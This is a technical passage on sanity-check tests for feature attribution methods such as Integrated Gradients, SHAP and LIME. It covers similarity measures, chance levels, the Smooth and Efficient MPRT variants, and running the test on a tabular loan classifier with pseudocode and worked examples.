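Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a reply to the workshop paper, showed that the result of the test can depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. The workshop paper had reported that Integrated Gradients barely responded to randomisation. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the top-down test on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, using 50 images and a black image as the baseline. The rank correlation stayed near 1 when they took absolute values but fell to 0 when they kept the signs, so Integrated Gradients passes by the signed measure. They added that this showed only that the evidence against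 the method was weak, not that the method was trustworthy. In their longer 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported the correlation both ways and found the same difference.

Part of the high score with absolute values came from pixels that could not have changed. Integrated Gradients gives exactly zero to any feature whose value equals the baseline, whatever the model, and nearly 80 per cent of a typical digit image is black. These pixels tie for last place in both lists. If a share p of the features is zero in both lists and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation to expect with many features is

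3p / [3p + (1 − p)²]

This gives a correlation of 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8. The first value agrees with Sundararajan and Taly's simulation, which found a correlation above 0.8. Even 20 per cent shared zeros produces a correlation of 0.48.

Tabular data has a problem similar to that of black backgrounds in images. A categorical feature such as loan purpose often takes up a dozen columns, one containing 1 and the others 0. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives eleven of the twelve columns a score of zero for every applicant. The tester can add the twelve scores into one score for the feature, or leave out columns where the applicant's value equals the baseline, as Sundararajan and Taly did with black pixels. The rule for leaving out columns should use only the input and the baseline, because a rule that used the scores could also remove features that the model ignores.

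Signed scores are the better default for testing parameter sensitivity. In a single-output model, however, a random output layer can flip the sign of the scores, and a coefficient near −1 may reflect only that flip. The tester should therefore report the coefficient for absolute scores alongside the one for signed scores.

### Putting attributions on a common scale

Different methods and models produce scores of very different sizes, so testers often rescale them first. Min-max scaling maps the smallest score to 0 and the largest to 1:

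(aᵢ − min a) / (max a − min a)

This moves the zero point. In the example, a score of zero becomes 0.43 in the trained attribution and 0.71 in the random one. The credit history, which contributed almost nothing in either model, now has middling scores of 0.41 and 0.64. The cosine similarity rises from −0.63 to 0.44, although neither explanation has changed. Taking absolute values afterwards has no effect because no negative scores are left.

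Dividing by the largest absolute score keeps zero in place, but the result depends on one extreme value. Binder and colleagues point out that the maximum of a sample from a normal distribution keeps growing as the sample grows, and that estimates of extreme values can have a very large variance. They suggest dividing by the root of the average second moment instead:

aᵢ / √[(a₁² + … + a_d²) / d]

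After this step, the average squared distance from zero is 1 for every attribution. Binder and colleagues prefer this step to normalizing by the standard deviation, which measures distance from the mean score, because a score of zero represents no contribution, while the mean doesn't represent anything in particular.

DFKI describes the second-moment method as robust to outliers, but it is robust only compared with the maximum. Suppose 19 of 20 scores have magnitude 1 and the last one grows from 1 to 10. The maximum grows by a factor of 10, and the square root of the second moment grows by a factor of 2.4. In a table with few columns, one dominant feature will always influence the scale.

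The simplest solution is to use a measure that doesn't need rescaling. Multiplying all scores by a positive number doesn't change any of the four measures above, and min-max scaling doesn't change Spearman's or Pearson's coefficient either. Rescaling matters for SSIM and the mean squared difference. Dividing each attribution by the square root of its second moment makes the mean squared difference between two attributions equal to 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity, so it adds no information beyond c.

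None of these measures shows whether the scores have become smaller overall. Sundararajan and Taly noticed that the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores approached zero as they randomised more layers, because the network's output for the original class fell sharply. The tester can record the change in size separately, for instance by dividing the sum of the absolute scores after randomisation by the sum before it.

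### The factor that both attributions share

After removing the black pixels, Sundararajan and Taly still found a rank correlation of about 0.4 between absolute scores from the trained network and the randomised ones. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model

f(x) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ

If the features are independent, the expected output when one knows only the features in the set S is

v(S) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ (for j in S) + Σ wⱼE[xⱼ] (for j not in S)

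Adding feature i to the set replaces wᵢE[xᵢ] with wᵢxᵢ, so v increases by wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), whichever features were already in S. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these increases, and since they are all equal,

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

The random model has the weights w′ᵢ, but the applicant is the same. Writing mᵢ for the distance |xᵢ − E[xᵢ]|, the absolute scores are |wᵢ|mᵢ before and |w′ᵢ|mᵢ after. Both lists contain the factor mᵢ, which does not depend on the model. If the two sets of weights are independent of each other and of the distances, the covariance of the absolute scores across features is

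E[|w|] · E[|w′|] · Var(m)

This is positive unless the applicant is equally far from the average on every feature. In the example, credit history has by far the largest random weight but still the smallest score.

With normal weights of mean zero and normally distributed features on a common scale, the Pearson correlation of the absolute scores is 2 / (π + 2), or 0.39, when there are many features. The rank correlation is a little under 0.5. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the non-black pixels of their images by pairs of random vectors and got an average rank correlation of 0.424, almost exactly the level at which their test had flattened out. The randomised network had therefore reached the lowest similarity this form of the test allows.

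With signed scores, the covariance is zero on average if the random weights have mean zero, but it varies more from draw to draw than it would without the shared factor. If one feature is far from its average and dominates both lists, the cosine similarity is close to 1 or −1.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* compared Integrated Gradients with and without its multiplier, the difference between input and baseline. Leaving out the multiplier nearly halved the SSIM scores on an Inception image classifier, but Spearman's coefficient was close to zero either way, so whether the multiplier seemed to matter depended on the similarity measure. On a text classifier, cosine similarity was also near zero both ways, probably because each word's score is a sum over many dimensions in which positive and negative values cancel. Kokhlikyan and her co-authors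 advise users to compare explanations with and without the multiplier.

The shared factor makes some comparisons between attribution methods unfair. The gradient of a linear model is w, with no factor mᵢ. A version of LIME that fits slopes to the feature values also returns approximately w. A second version, which records only whether each feature keeps its original value, returns approximately wᵢ times the feature's distance from its replacement value. With absolute scores, SHAP and this second version of LIME will look less sensitive to the parameters than the gradient does, even if all three explain the linear model correctly.

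Dividing each SHAP score by xᵢ − E[xᵢ] would remove that factor in a linear model, but the result is unstable for features near their average, and in a neural network the relation holds only approximately. It is safer to estimate how similar two explanations would be if their weights were unrelated. The tester keeps the applicant's values of xᵢ − E[xᵢ], multiplies them by many pairs of random weight vectors, and calculates the similarity within each pair using the same measure as the real test. The tester can then compare the real score with these baseline scores.

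### Similarity by chance

Two unrelated attributions rarely have a similarity of exactly zero, even without a shared factor. If one ranking is fixed and the other is a random order, every order being equally likely, Spearman's coefficient has mean 0 and standard deviation

1 / √(d − 1)

Pearson's coefficient has the same mean and standard deviation if one shuffles the scores of one list at random. The spread is large for the number of features that many tabular models have:

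| Features | Standard deviation of ρ | Average absolute value of ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The last column is exact for four features and uses a normal approximation for the rest. It matters when a tester drops the sign of the coefficient itself, for example to count a complete reversal as high similarity. The chance level is then well above zero. With ten features, unrelated explanations would produce an average absolute coefficient of 0.27, so that value is not evidence that a quarter of the explanation has survived.

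Other measures have different chance levels. For two random rankings of d features, the expected top-k overlap is k/d, so two lists of 20 features share a quarter of their top five on average. If the scores are normal with mean zero, the cosine similarity of two unrelated lists is about 0, but taking absolute values first raises it to about 2/π, or 0.64. A cosine of 0.6 between absolute attributions may therefore be no better than chance.

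Image researchers have rarely had to think about this spread, because the rank correlation between two random maps with tens of thousands of pixels has a standard deviation below 0.01. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures on randomly generated maps and found average rank correlations within 0.002 of zero. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) did the same with 100 pairs of random maps and got averages between 0.009 and 0.037 for its three measures. For tabular data, the tester needs the spread as well as the average over random pairs, because the average is zero for signed rankings however few features there are.

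Adding more applicants does little to reduce this spread. In a linear model the gradient is the same for everyone, so 1,000 applicants give the same score 1,000 times. In a neural network the scores differ but still come from the same random weights. Drawing new random weights helps more. With 20 features and ten independent draws, the standard error of the mean coefficient is about 0.23 / √10, or 0.07.

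How the tester combines the applicants' scores also affects the result. DFKI mentions the minimum similarity across inputs as a measure of worst-case stability. For parameter sensitivity, the worst case is instead the applicant with the highest similarity, because an explanation that doesn't change when the parameters do is suspicious.

### Why noise scores well

Random scores do well on the test, and Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM. Hold the means and variances in a window fixed and assume that the covariance σ₁₂ is not negative. The first factor of the formula is then constant, and the second grows with σ₁₂, so the absolute value of SSIM is smallest when σ₁₂ = 0. At that point it is at most

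C₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

With the usual C₂ = 0.0009 for scores between 0 and 1, and variances of 0.05, this limit is about 0.009. Independent noise has zero covariance, so it gets this nearly perfect score.

A method doesn't have to be pure noise to benefit. Suppose each attribution is the sum of a part that depends on the model and an unrelated random part, and that the model-dependent part accounts for a share q of the variance. For Pearson's coefficient and many features,

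observed correlation = q × correlation of the model-dependent parts

If a method without noise has a correlation of 0.4 after randomisation, its explanation has changed considerably. Another method, with q = 0.5, may have a correlation of 0.8 between the model-dependent parts of its explanations. It also scores 0.4 but responds much less to the weights, so the test score alone is not enough to distinguish the two methods.

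For LIME and sampled versions of SHAP, the tester can estimate q from the repeat similarity, the score between two runs on the unchanged model. This doesn't work for the noise Binder and colleagues describe. They cite evidence that the gradients of deep ReLU networks vary so sharply from one input to the next that they statistically resemble noise. But the gradient at any one input is the same on every run, so its repeat similarity is 1. One can also object that the gradient isn't noise, since it correctly describes the network's slope at that point. Binder and colleagues answer that this slope has little to do with the prediction.

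In the Inception experiments, both with and without the multiplier, an error measure for the explanations rose sharply after the first few layers were randomised. The researchers attributed this to a less smooth network and noisier gradients, so some of the drop in similarity may reflect the roughness of the randomised model.

The theorem carries over to correlations with some changes. Binder and colleagues prove a version for Spearman's coefficient, again assuming a non-negative covariance, now of the ranks. They also say that this covariance is non-negative exactly when the covariance of the scores is. That is not true in general, since the two lists of six numbers above have a positive covariance and a negative rank correlation. The theorem still holds, because one can state the assumption directly for ranks.

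The assumption matters more for signed correlations than for SSIM on image maps. If a tester treats the lowest coefficient as the best, a method whose scores all change sign gets −1 and beats random noise, which averages 0. If the tester uses the absolute value of the coefficient, noise averages 0.18 on a small table with 20 features, which is good but not perfect. If the tester uses the cosine of absolute scores, noise gets about 0.64, which is worse than the 0 for two explanations that each put all their weight on a different feature.

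The mean squared difference has the same weakness as SSIM. When Binder and colleagues scaled attributions by the second moment, the difference between trained and randomised models came close to 2 for the gradient and Integrated Gradients on three image classifiers. Two unrelated lists with mean zero would also give a value of 2, so this result could reflect either a strong response to the weights or explanations that were noisy from the start.

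Binder and colleagues would therefore use the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, not to compare methods. Smooth MPRT, a revised test, averages explanations over noisy inputs to try to reduce the noise before the comparison. For the ordinary test, a defensible yes-or-no decision needs two reference values for each method. A score clearly below the repeat similarity shows that the explanation responded to the weights, and a score clearly above the chance level, including any shared factor, shows that some of the original explanation remained.

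## Revised tests that allow for noise and layer order

Noisy explanations score well on the ordinary test, and top-down randomisation leaves much of the model in place. Hedström and colleagues tried to correct both problems with two revised tests. Smooth MPRT averages out noise before comparing explanations. Efficient MPRT replaces the comparison with a measure of how much more evenly the attribution scores are spread once the model is random. Both tests date from a 2023 workshop paper by Hedström, Weber and colleagues, *Sanity Checks Revisited*. The Quantus library includes them, according to its package page, *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*.

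### Smooth MPRT

For one input x, the procedure is:

1. Make N copies of x and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Compute an attribution for every copy with the trained model, and average the N attributions feature by feature.
3. Randomise the model bottom-up as far as layer l, compute attributions for the same N copies, and average these too.
4. Calculate the similarity score of the two averages.

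If eᵢ is the attribution of copy i from the trained model, êᵢ the one from the randomised model, and ρ the similarity measure, the score is

ρ( (1/N) Σ eᵢ , (1/N) Σ êᵢ )

As in the ordinary test, a low score is good.

Averaging helps because the noise differs from copy to copy, while the part of the explanation that reflects the model stays roughly the same. If q is again the model-dependent share of one explanation's variance, and the noise is independent between copies, the share in the average of N explanations is

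q / [q + (1 − q) / N]

The two methods from the previous section both scored 0.4. One had no noise, and the other had q = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8 between the model-dependent parts. Averaging over 50 copies raises the noisy method's q from 0.5 to 0.98 and its score to 0.78, while the noise-free method stays at 0.4. The tester can now see that the noisy method responds less to the weights. Most of the gain comes from the first 20 copies, which give a score of 0.76, and 300 copies raise it only to 0.80.

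Hedström and colleagues compared N = 50 with the ordinary test (N = 1) on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They applied seven attribution methods to the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and measured similarity by SSIM. With averaging, gradient-based methods such as SmoothGrad did clearly worse because their explanations before and after randomisation became more similar. Results for Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z⁺, a form of relevance propagation that follows only positive contributions, hardly changed. The largest SSIM gap between any two methods during randomisation fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

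The direction of this change agrees with the theorem that noise lowers similarity scores, but averaging removed only about a tenth of the gap between methods. The rest must have other causes, such as real differences in how the methods use the weights, or noise that remains after averaging.

To choose N, Hedström and colleagues tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies and calculated the area under each similarity curve. The area changed sharply up to 50 copies and only slightly after that, so they recommend N = 50. With this setting, a complete bottom-up curve for the four-layer loan classifier takes 250 explanations per applicant, compared with five in the ordinary test. The trained model and each of the four randomised versions need 50 explanations. If LIME evaluates 5,000 altered copies for each explanation, one applicant requires 1.25 million model outputs.

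Besides the extra computation, Hedström and colleagues point to a problem of interpretation. Users of an attribution method see its noise, so a test that removes the noise may reveal little about how the method performs in practice. The average gradient over many noisy copies of the input approaches the gradient of a blurred version of the network, in which each output is an average over nearby inputs. Smooth MPRT therefore tests how well the gradient explains this blurred network. Some attribution methods, including SmoothGrad, already average over noisy copies, so the test adds little for them and makes them hard to distinguish from the plain gradient.

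### Efficient MPRT

Efficient MPRT uses only two models, the trained one and a fully random one, so the order of the layers doesn't matter. For each input, the tester computes one attribution with each model, calculates the entropy ξ of both, and reports the relative increase:

score = (ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

Here a high score is good. Entropy measures how evenly a set of items is spread over categories. The items are the attribution scores, and the categories are the B bins of a histogram. If pₖ is the share of scores that fall into bin k, then

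ξ = − Σ pₖ ln pₖ

with empty bins counting as zero. *Fixing What Is Broken* (2024), an early draft of the work, specifies bins of equal size. Entropy is zero if all scores fall into one bin and reaches its maximum, ln B, if every bin holds the same number.

Suppose a loan model has eight features, and an applicant's attribution is

(8, 2.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0)

With four bins between the smallest and the largest score, each bin is 2 wide. Six scores fall into the lowest bin, one into the next, none into the third and one into the highest. The entropy is

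ξ before = −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.125 ln 0.125 + 0.125 ln 0.125) = 0.74

After randomisation, the attribution for the same applicant is

(1.5, −4, 0.5, 2.5, −1.5, 4, −0.5, −2.5)

The bins now run from −4 to 4, and each holds two scores, so the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. The Efficient MPRT score is (1.39 − 0.74) / 0.74 = 0.88.

The test is based on the idea that a random model's predictions are less informative, so a faithful explanation of it should also carry less information, and its scores should look more like random numbers. The draft assumes, without proof, that the explanation's entropy rises in proportion to the entropy of the model's output. A method that assigns random scores has high entropy from the start, so its entropy hardly changes and it gets a score near zero. This is an advantage over the ordinary test, in which such a method does extremely well. The bins stretch with the range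 of the scores, so the tester doesn't need to rescale the attributions or drop their signs.

However, entropy depends only on which scores occur, not on which feature has which score. If randomisation reversed the applicant's original attribution, so that the first feature went from 8 to 0 and the last from 0 to 8, the rank correlation would be −1 but the Efficient MPRT score would be zero. Now suppose the random model produced the same eight scores as above, but in descending order:

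(4, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, −2.5, −4)

The features would have the same ranking as before randomisation, with a rank correlation of 1, and the Efficient MPRT score would still be 0.88. A high score shows that the distribution of attribution values changed, but it does not show whether other features became important.

| Test | Good result | Explanations per applicant for four layers |
|---|---|---|
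| Ordinary MPRT, layer by layer | Low similarity | 5 |
| Smooth MPRT, N = 50 | Low similarity | 250 |
| Efficient MPRT | Large rise in entropy | 2 |

### How the rankings changed

Hedström and colleagues ran Efficient MPRT with 100 bins on four image classifiers: VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on 300 ImageNet images, and two small LeNet-type convolutional networks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The LeNets had accuracies of 98.14 and 87.44 per cent. They compared ten attribution methods and a control that assigned scores at random. The ten methods included GradientSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, but not LIME or Kernel SHAP.

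No attribution method was best on all four classifiers, and none reached the entropy of purely random scores even when the whole model was random. The shape of the entropy curves also varied between networks. Hedström and colleagues expected this variation, partly because of ResNet's skip connections, and it is one reason they omit the intermediate steps.

The ordinary test and Efficient MPRT ranked the methods very differently. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 test, ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad under Efficient MPRT. A claim such as "the gradient is more sensitive to the parameters than Guided Backpropagation" can therefore depend on the test. The disagreement doesn't settle which ranking is right, because the ordinary test measures whether the explanation stays in place, while Efficient MPRT measures whether its scores spread out.

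The random control consistently ranked lower under Efficient MPRT than under the ordinary test, as intended. But in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad and LRP-ε, another form of relevance propagation, ranked below it by small margins. Since the control's entropy hardly changes, the entropy of those explanations rose very little at most, and may have fallen. Either the methods failed to respond when the model lost everything it had learned, or they responded in a way that entropy doesn't capture. Hedström and colleagues report that every method's explanations changed to some degree when the model became random, so all of them pass if the test is used as a yes-or-no check.

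They also name two weaknesses of the entropy score. It can vary with the task or the data, for example with the size of the objects in the images, and it depends on the number of bins. They chose 100 bins by experiment. Standard statistical rules for choosing the number gave inconsistent results in their early trials, partly because they assume normally distributed data.

### Testing the tests

When three versions of a test disagree, researchers need a way to decide which one to trust. In a tutorial, Hedström (2024) defines meta-evaluation as evaluating the evaluation method itself. The MetaQuantus library does this by checking whether a test's results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones.

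The library disturbs either the inputs, by adding uniform noise, or the model, by multiplying every weight by a random factor. Each kind of disturbance has a minor and a disruptive strength. Four criteria then describe how the test behaves:

- Under minor disturbance, its scores should keep a similar distribution.
- Under minor disturbance, it should rank the attribution methods as before.
- Under disruptive disturbance, the distribution of its scores should change.
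- Under disruptive disturbance, the attribution methods should get worse results.

Each criterion gives a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal. The library takes the mean of the four, and Hedström and colleagues average it over input and model disturbances. They did this for four groups of attribution methods on each of the four classifiers, which makes 16 settings, with five disturbances per run and three runs. Six of the 16 results, with standard deviations, are:

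| Classifier | Attribution methods | Efficient | Smooth | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | GradientSHAP, Integrated Gradients | 0.690 ± 0.051 | 0.608 ± 0.111 | 0.550 ± 0.030 |
| LeNet, MNIST | Saliency (the absolute gradient), LRP-z⁺, input × gradient | 0.740 ± 0.036 | 0.580 ± 0.006 | 0.600 ± 0.048 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | Guided Backpropagation, GradientSHAP, GradCAM, LRP-ε, Saliency | 0.626 ± 0.064 | 0.680 ± 0.023 | 0.647 ± 0.057 |
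| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Gradient, GradCAM, LRP-ε, Guided Backpropagation | 0.646 ± 0.052 | 0.678 ± 0.050 | 0.673 ± 0.057 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Gradient, GradCAM, LRP-ε, Guided Backpropagation | 0.630 ± 0.041 | 0.688 ± 0.052 | 0.637 ± 0.053 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Saliency, LRP-z⁺, input × gradient | 0.651 ± 0.047 | 0.649 ± 0.051 | 0.650 ± 0.050 |

Hedström and colleagues conclude that the revised tests are generally more reliable, but note that not all the differences are statistically significant. One of the revised tests has the highest average in each of the 16 settings. In eight of them, however, the ordinary test has a higher average than the other revised test, and in the last row the three averages are practically equal.

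The averages over all 16 settings are 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the ordinary test. Nearly all of Efficient MPRT's lead comes from the small LeNet models, where it averages 0.67 against 0.60 for the ordinary test. On the two ImageNet models, it averages 0.625 against 0.623. None of these averages is high, given that a test that always gave each attribution method the same fixed score would get about 0.5. Such a test would be perfectly consistent under minor disturbance but wouldn't react at all to disruptive disturbance.

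The table contains no evidence about layer order, one of the problems the revised tests were meant to solve. MetaQuantus requires a single score per input, so Hedström and colleagues used fully random models for all three tests. This removes the effect of layer order from the ordinary test too, and they expected it to improve the results of the ordinary and smooth tests.

A test can also do well in meta-evaluation without measuring the right thing. Efficient MPRT could be perfectly stable under minor disturbances and still give a score of zero to an explanation whose feature ranking had been reversed. Hedström and colleagues advise against judging an attribution method by any single metric.

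### Noisy copies of a loan application

Hedström notes that Quantus and MetaQuantus can also handle tabular data, but the experiments on the two revised tests used only images. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, used Quantus to evaluate LIME, Kernel SHAP and a third method on 32 tabular datasets. They left out randomisation tests because they considered these usually more useful in deep learning, where the structure of the parameters is central to the explanation. The claims below about tabular data are therefore inferred from the definitions of the tests, not from experiments.

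Smooth MPRT relies on the assumption that a slightly noisy input is still plausible, as it is for a photograph. But suppose loan purpose takes up three columns and an applicant has the values (0, 1, 0), meaning "car". Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 might turn this into (0.13, 0.82, −0.24), which doesn't represent any purpose. The network will still return a number, but it wasn't trained on such values, so the averaged explanation partly describes its behaviour on impossible applicants. Many tabular models have this problem because categorical features are commonly one-hot encoded in this way. Pereira and colleagues encoded all of theirs like this.

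The noise level is another difficulty. Hedström and colleagues follow a rule from the work on SmoothGrad that fixes the ratio of σ to the range of values in the input, and they set the level to 0.2. For pixels between 0 and 1, σ is then about 0.2. In the five-feature example of the previous section, the applicant's values ran from 2 standard deviations below the average to 4 above it. The range is 6, so σ would be 1.2 standard deviations. That is more than the applicant's own distance from the average on three of the five features, and the noisy copies would be very different people. (Hedström and colleagues also print σ as 0.2 divided by the range, which would give 0.03 here. The two readings agree only when the range is 1, so anyone using the test should check which one the software applies.)

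A tabular version could add noise to the numerical columns, with a separate and much smaller σ for each, and leave the categories unchanged. Counts such as the number of late payments would need rounding. It could instead average over real applicants similar to the one in question, though in a small dataset even the closest matches may not be very similar.

A simpler way to reduce the sampling noise of LIME and Kernel SHAP is to run the method several times on the unchanged applicant with different seeds and average the results. This produces no additional invalid rows and requires no choice of σ. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which compared LIME and SHAP before and after grouping a numerical feature into intervals, used repeated runs to set a threshold. The researchers compared results from the unaltered condition for every pair of seeds, and called a change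 large only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of these differences. Repeating the runs doesn't help with the plain gradient, which doesn't vary between runs.

### Entropy with few features

Efficient MPRT avoids the problem of noisy copies but has a different problem with tables with few features. A histogram of d scores can fill at most d bins, so its entropy can't exceed ln d, however many bins there are. With 10 features the limit is ln 10, or about 2.30, and the attribution reaches it whenever all 10 scores fall into different bins. With 100 bins, this happens about 63 per cent of the time if the scores are uniform random numbers. If just two scores share a bin, the entropy is 2.16, still 94 per cent of the maximum.

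A trained model's attribution can also be at the limit, even if one feature dominates it. The eight-feature attribution from the worked example,

(8, 2.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0)

has an entropy of 0.74 with four bins. With 100 bins, each bin is 0.08 wide and all eight scores fall into different ones, so the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08. The attribution from the random model has the same entropy. The Efficient MPRT score is therefore 0.88 with four bins and 0 with 100, for the same pair of explanations. An image of 224 by 224 pixels doesn't have this problem, because each of the 100 bins holds about 500 pixels on average.

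Using fewer bins makes room for a rise, but the result then depends heavily on where the boundaries lie. One can avoid bins by measuring how evenly the attribution is shared among the features. DEEL's *Complexity*, a page of documentation for explainability software, gives the formula:

ξ = − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σ |aⱼ|

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the sum of the absolute scores. Pereira and colleagues used this kind of entropy to measure how complex an explanation is, and they note that it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of features. In the example it rises from 1.02 to 1.88, a relative increase of 0.84. Hedström and colleagues did not try this modified test, which ignores the signs of the scores. They saw keeping the signs as one of the histogram's advantages.

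It is also less clear that entropy should rise for a loan classifier. An ImageNet model that puts nearly all its probability on one class has an output entropy near 0, and a random model that spreads its prediction evenly over 1,000 classes has an entropy of 6.9. A loan model that gives an applicant an 80 per cent chance of repaying already has an output entropy of 0.50, and the maximum is ln 2, or 0.69. If the trained model relies on many features about equally, a faithful attribution already divides the prediction almost evenly among them, so randomisation can hardly make the shares more even. A low Efficient MPRT score would then reflect the model rather than a fault in the attribution method. For a small table, entropy can therefore at best supplement the rank correlation between attributions from the trained and fully random models.

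## Running the test on a tabular classifier with LIME and SHAP

For a table with few columns, the practical choice is the ordinary test of randomising a layer, recomputing the explanation, and comparing the two lists of attributions with Spearman's coefficient. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's outputs, so the test is easy to program. It is also easy to get wrong without noticing, because both programs return plausible numbers whichever model they are given.

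### The procedure in pseudocode

The following version randomises one layer at a time in the four-layer loan classifier.

```
train network f on the training rows
choose 100 test rows, a background set B and the class c to explain
E = new explainer for f, using B
for each row:
    A[row]  = E.explain(row, c)
    A2[row] = the same again with a new explainer seed
    repeat[row] = similarity(A[row], A2[row])

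for draw = 1 to 20:
    for layer in fc1, fc2, fc3, fc4:
        g = deep copy of f
        give this layer of g random weights and biases (seed = draw)
        put g in evaluation mode
        E = new explainer for g, using B and the same settings
        for each row:
            score[row] = similarity(A[row], E.explain(row, c))
        mean[layer, draw]   = average of score over the rows
        output[layer, draw] = correlation of f(row) and g(row)

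for each layer: report the average, spread and range
                of mean[layer, draw] over the 20 draws
```

For a bottom-up curve, the tester copies the network once per draw, before looping over the layers, so that each randomised layer stays random as the loop continues. For full randomisation, the tester overwrites all four layers of the copy at once.

The rows should come from outside the training data and cover the whole range of predicted risk. It is best to choose them before looking at any explanations. The same rows, background set and settings then apply to every model in the test.

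Without the copy, the second pass of the loop would start from a network that already has one random layer, making the randomisation cumulative instead of independent. Xplique clones the model internally, but in a hand-written loop the tester has to make the copy.

The tester also has to build a new explainer for each altered model. According to the SHAP documentation, each row of Kernel SHAP values adds up to the model's output minus an expected value that the explainer stores. Suppose the average score on the background data is 2 for the trained network and −1 for the randomised one, whose output is g(x). If the tester overwrites the weights but keeps the old explainer, the values will add up to g(x) − 2 instead of g(x) + 1, and the regression will spread the error of 3 over the features.

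Quantus avoids this problem if the tester uses it correctly. In Hedström's tutorial notebook, the call leaves the list of precomputed attributions empty and passes in an explanation function, which Quantus can then call on each altered model. An explanation function written for LIME must use the model it receives as an argument. If it uses a global variable called `model` instead, it will explain the trained network every time.

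### A network to check by hand

A small example with known answers is the quickest way to find mistakes in the code. Take a network with four features, two hidden units and no non-linear function:

f(x) = v · Wx, with W = [[2, 1, 0, −1], [1, 0, 1, −1]] and v = (1, 0.5)

The two layers multiply out to a single list of weights, w = vW = (2.5, 1, 0.5, −1.5). The applicant's differences from the average are (1, 2, −1, 0.5). If the features are independent, each SHAP score is the weight times the difference, which gives (2.5, 2, −0.5, −0.75).

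In one run, we replace the output weights v with (−1, 0.5). In another, we restore the original v and replace the first layer with W = [[−1, 0, 2, 1], [1, 2, −2, 4]].

| Model | Combined weights w | SHAP scores | Spearman, with signs | Spearman, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (2.5, 1, 0.5, −1.5) | (2.5, 2, −0.5, −0.75) | 1 | 1 |
| v replaced | (−1.5, −1, 0.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −2, −0.5, 0.25) | −0.8 | 0.6 |
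| W replaced | (−0.5, 1, 1, 3) | (−0.5, 2, −1, 1.5) | 0 | −0.2 |

For the second row, the signed scores have the ranks (1, 2, 3, 4) before and (3, 4, 2, 1) after. The squared differences add up to 4 + 4 + 1 + 9 = 18, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 18/60 = −0.8. The absolute scores have the ranks (1, 2, 4, 3) before and (2, 1, 3, 4) after. Their squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 0.6.

As a second check, the scores should sum to f(x) minus the average output, which is 3.25 for the trained network, −3.75 with the new v and 2 with the new W.

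We can learn almost nothing about the two layers from these coefficients. Four features can be ranked in 24 orders, and five of those have a coefficient of 0.6 or more with any given order. A coefficient of 0.6 or more would therefore occur by chance in 21 per cent of cases, and one of −0.8 or less in 17 per cent.

Suppose we draw both output weights many times from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The ranking by absolute size then depends only on their ratio, so we can calculate the probability of every possible ranking. The ranking stays the same in a quarter of the draws, and the average absolute coefficient is 0.46. If we redraw the first layer instead, the average is only 0.15. This remainder comes from the applicant's distances, which multiply the weights in both lists.

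The signed coefficient averages zero in both cases because any set of random weights is as likely as its negative. For the output layer, however, about four draws in five give a coefficient of at least 0.8 in absolute value, half of them positive and half negative. The example reproduces the problem of a narrow layer before a single output in a form that anyone can check.

### LIME: binning and the list of features

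LIME's default treatment of continuous features can have a surprisingly large effect on the test result. The LIME package sorts the values of each continuous feature into quartiles. For each feature, its linear model then receives a 1 if an altered copy falls into the same quartile as the applicant and a 0 otherwise. A coefficient for income therefore describes the effect of being in the applicant's income bracket compared with all the others, not the effect of one more unit of income.

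In a linear model with independent features, this coefficient is approximately the weight times the difference between the feature's average inside the applicant's quartile and its average in the other three. If the features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top quartile has an average of 1.27 and the rest an average of −0.42. The coefficient is therefore about 1.70 times the weight for an applicant in the top quartile, and 0.43 times the weight for one in the quartile just above the middle.

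Applied to the example above, each method multiplies the same weights by different factors:

| | SHAP | LIME with slopes | LIME with quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | (1, 2, −1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1.70, 1.70, −1.70, 0.43) |
| v replaced, with signs | −0.80 | −0.95 | −0.80 |
| v replaced, absolute | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| W replaced, with signs | 0.00 | −0.95 | 0.40 |
| W replaced, absolute | −0.20 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

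(Tied scores share an average rank here. In practice, LIME's sampling noise would break the ties one way or the other.)

All three columns describe the same networks correctly. The differences come from the factors, not from how well the methods reflect the parameters. But a tester who had only the third row would conclude that LIME with quartiles ignores the output layer, and one who had only the fourth would think that LIME's two settings behave in opposite ways.

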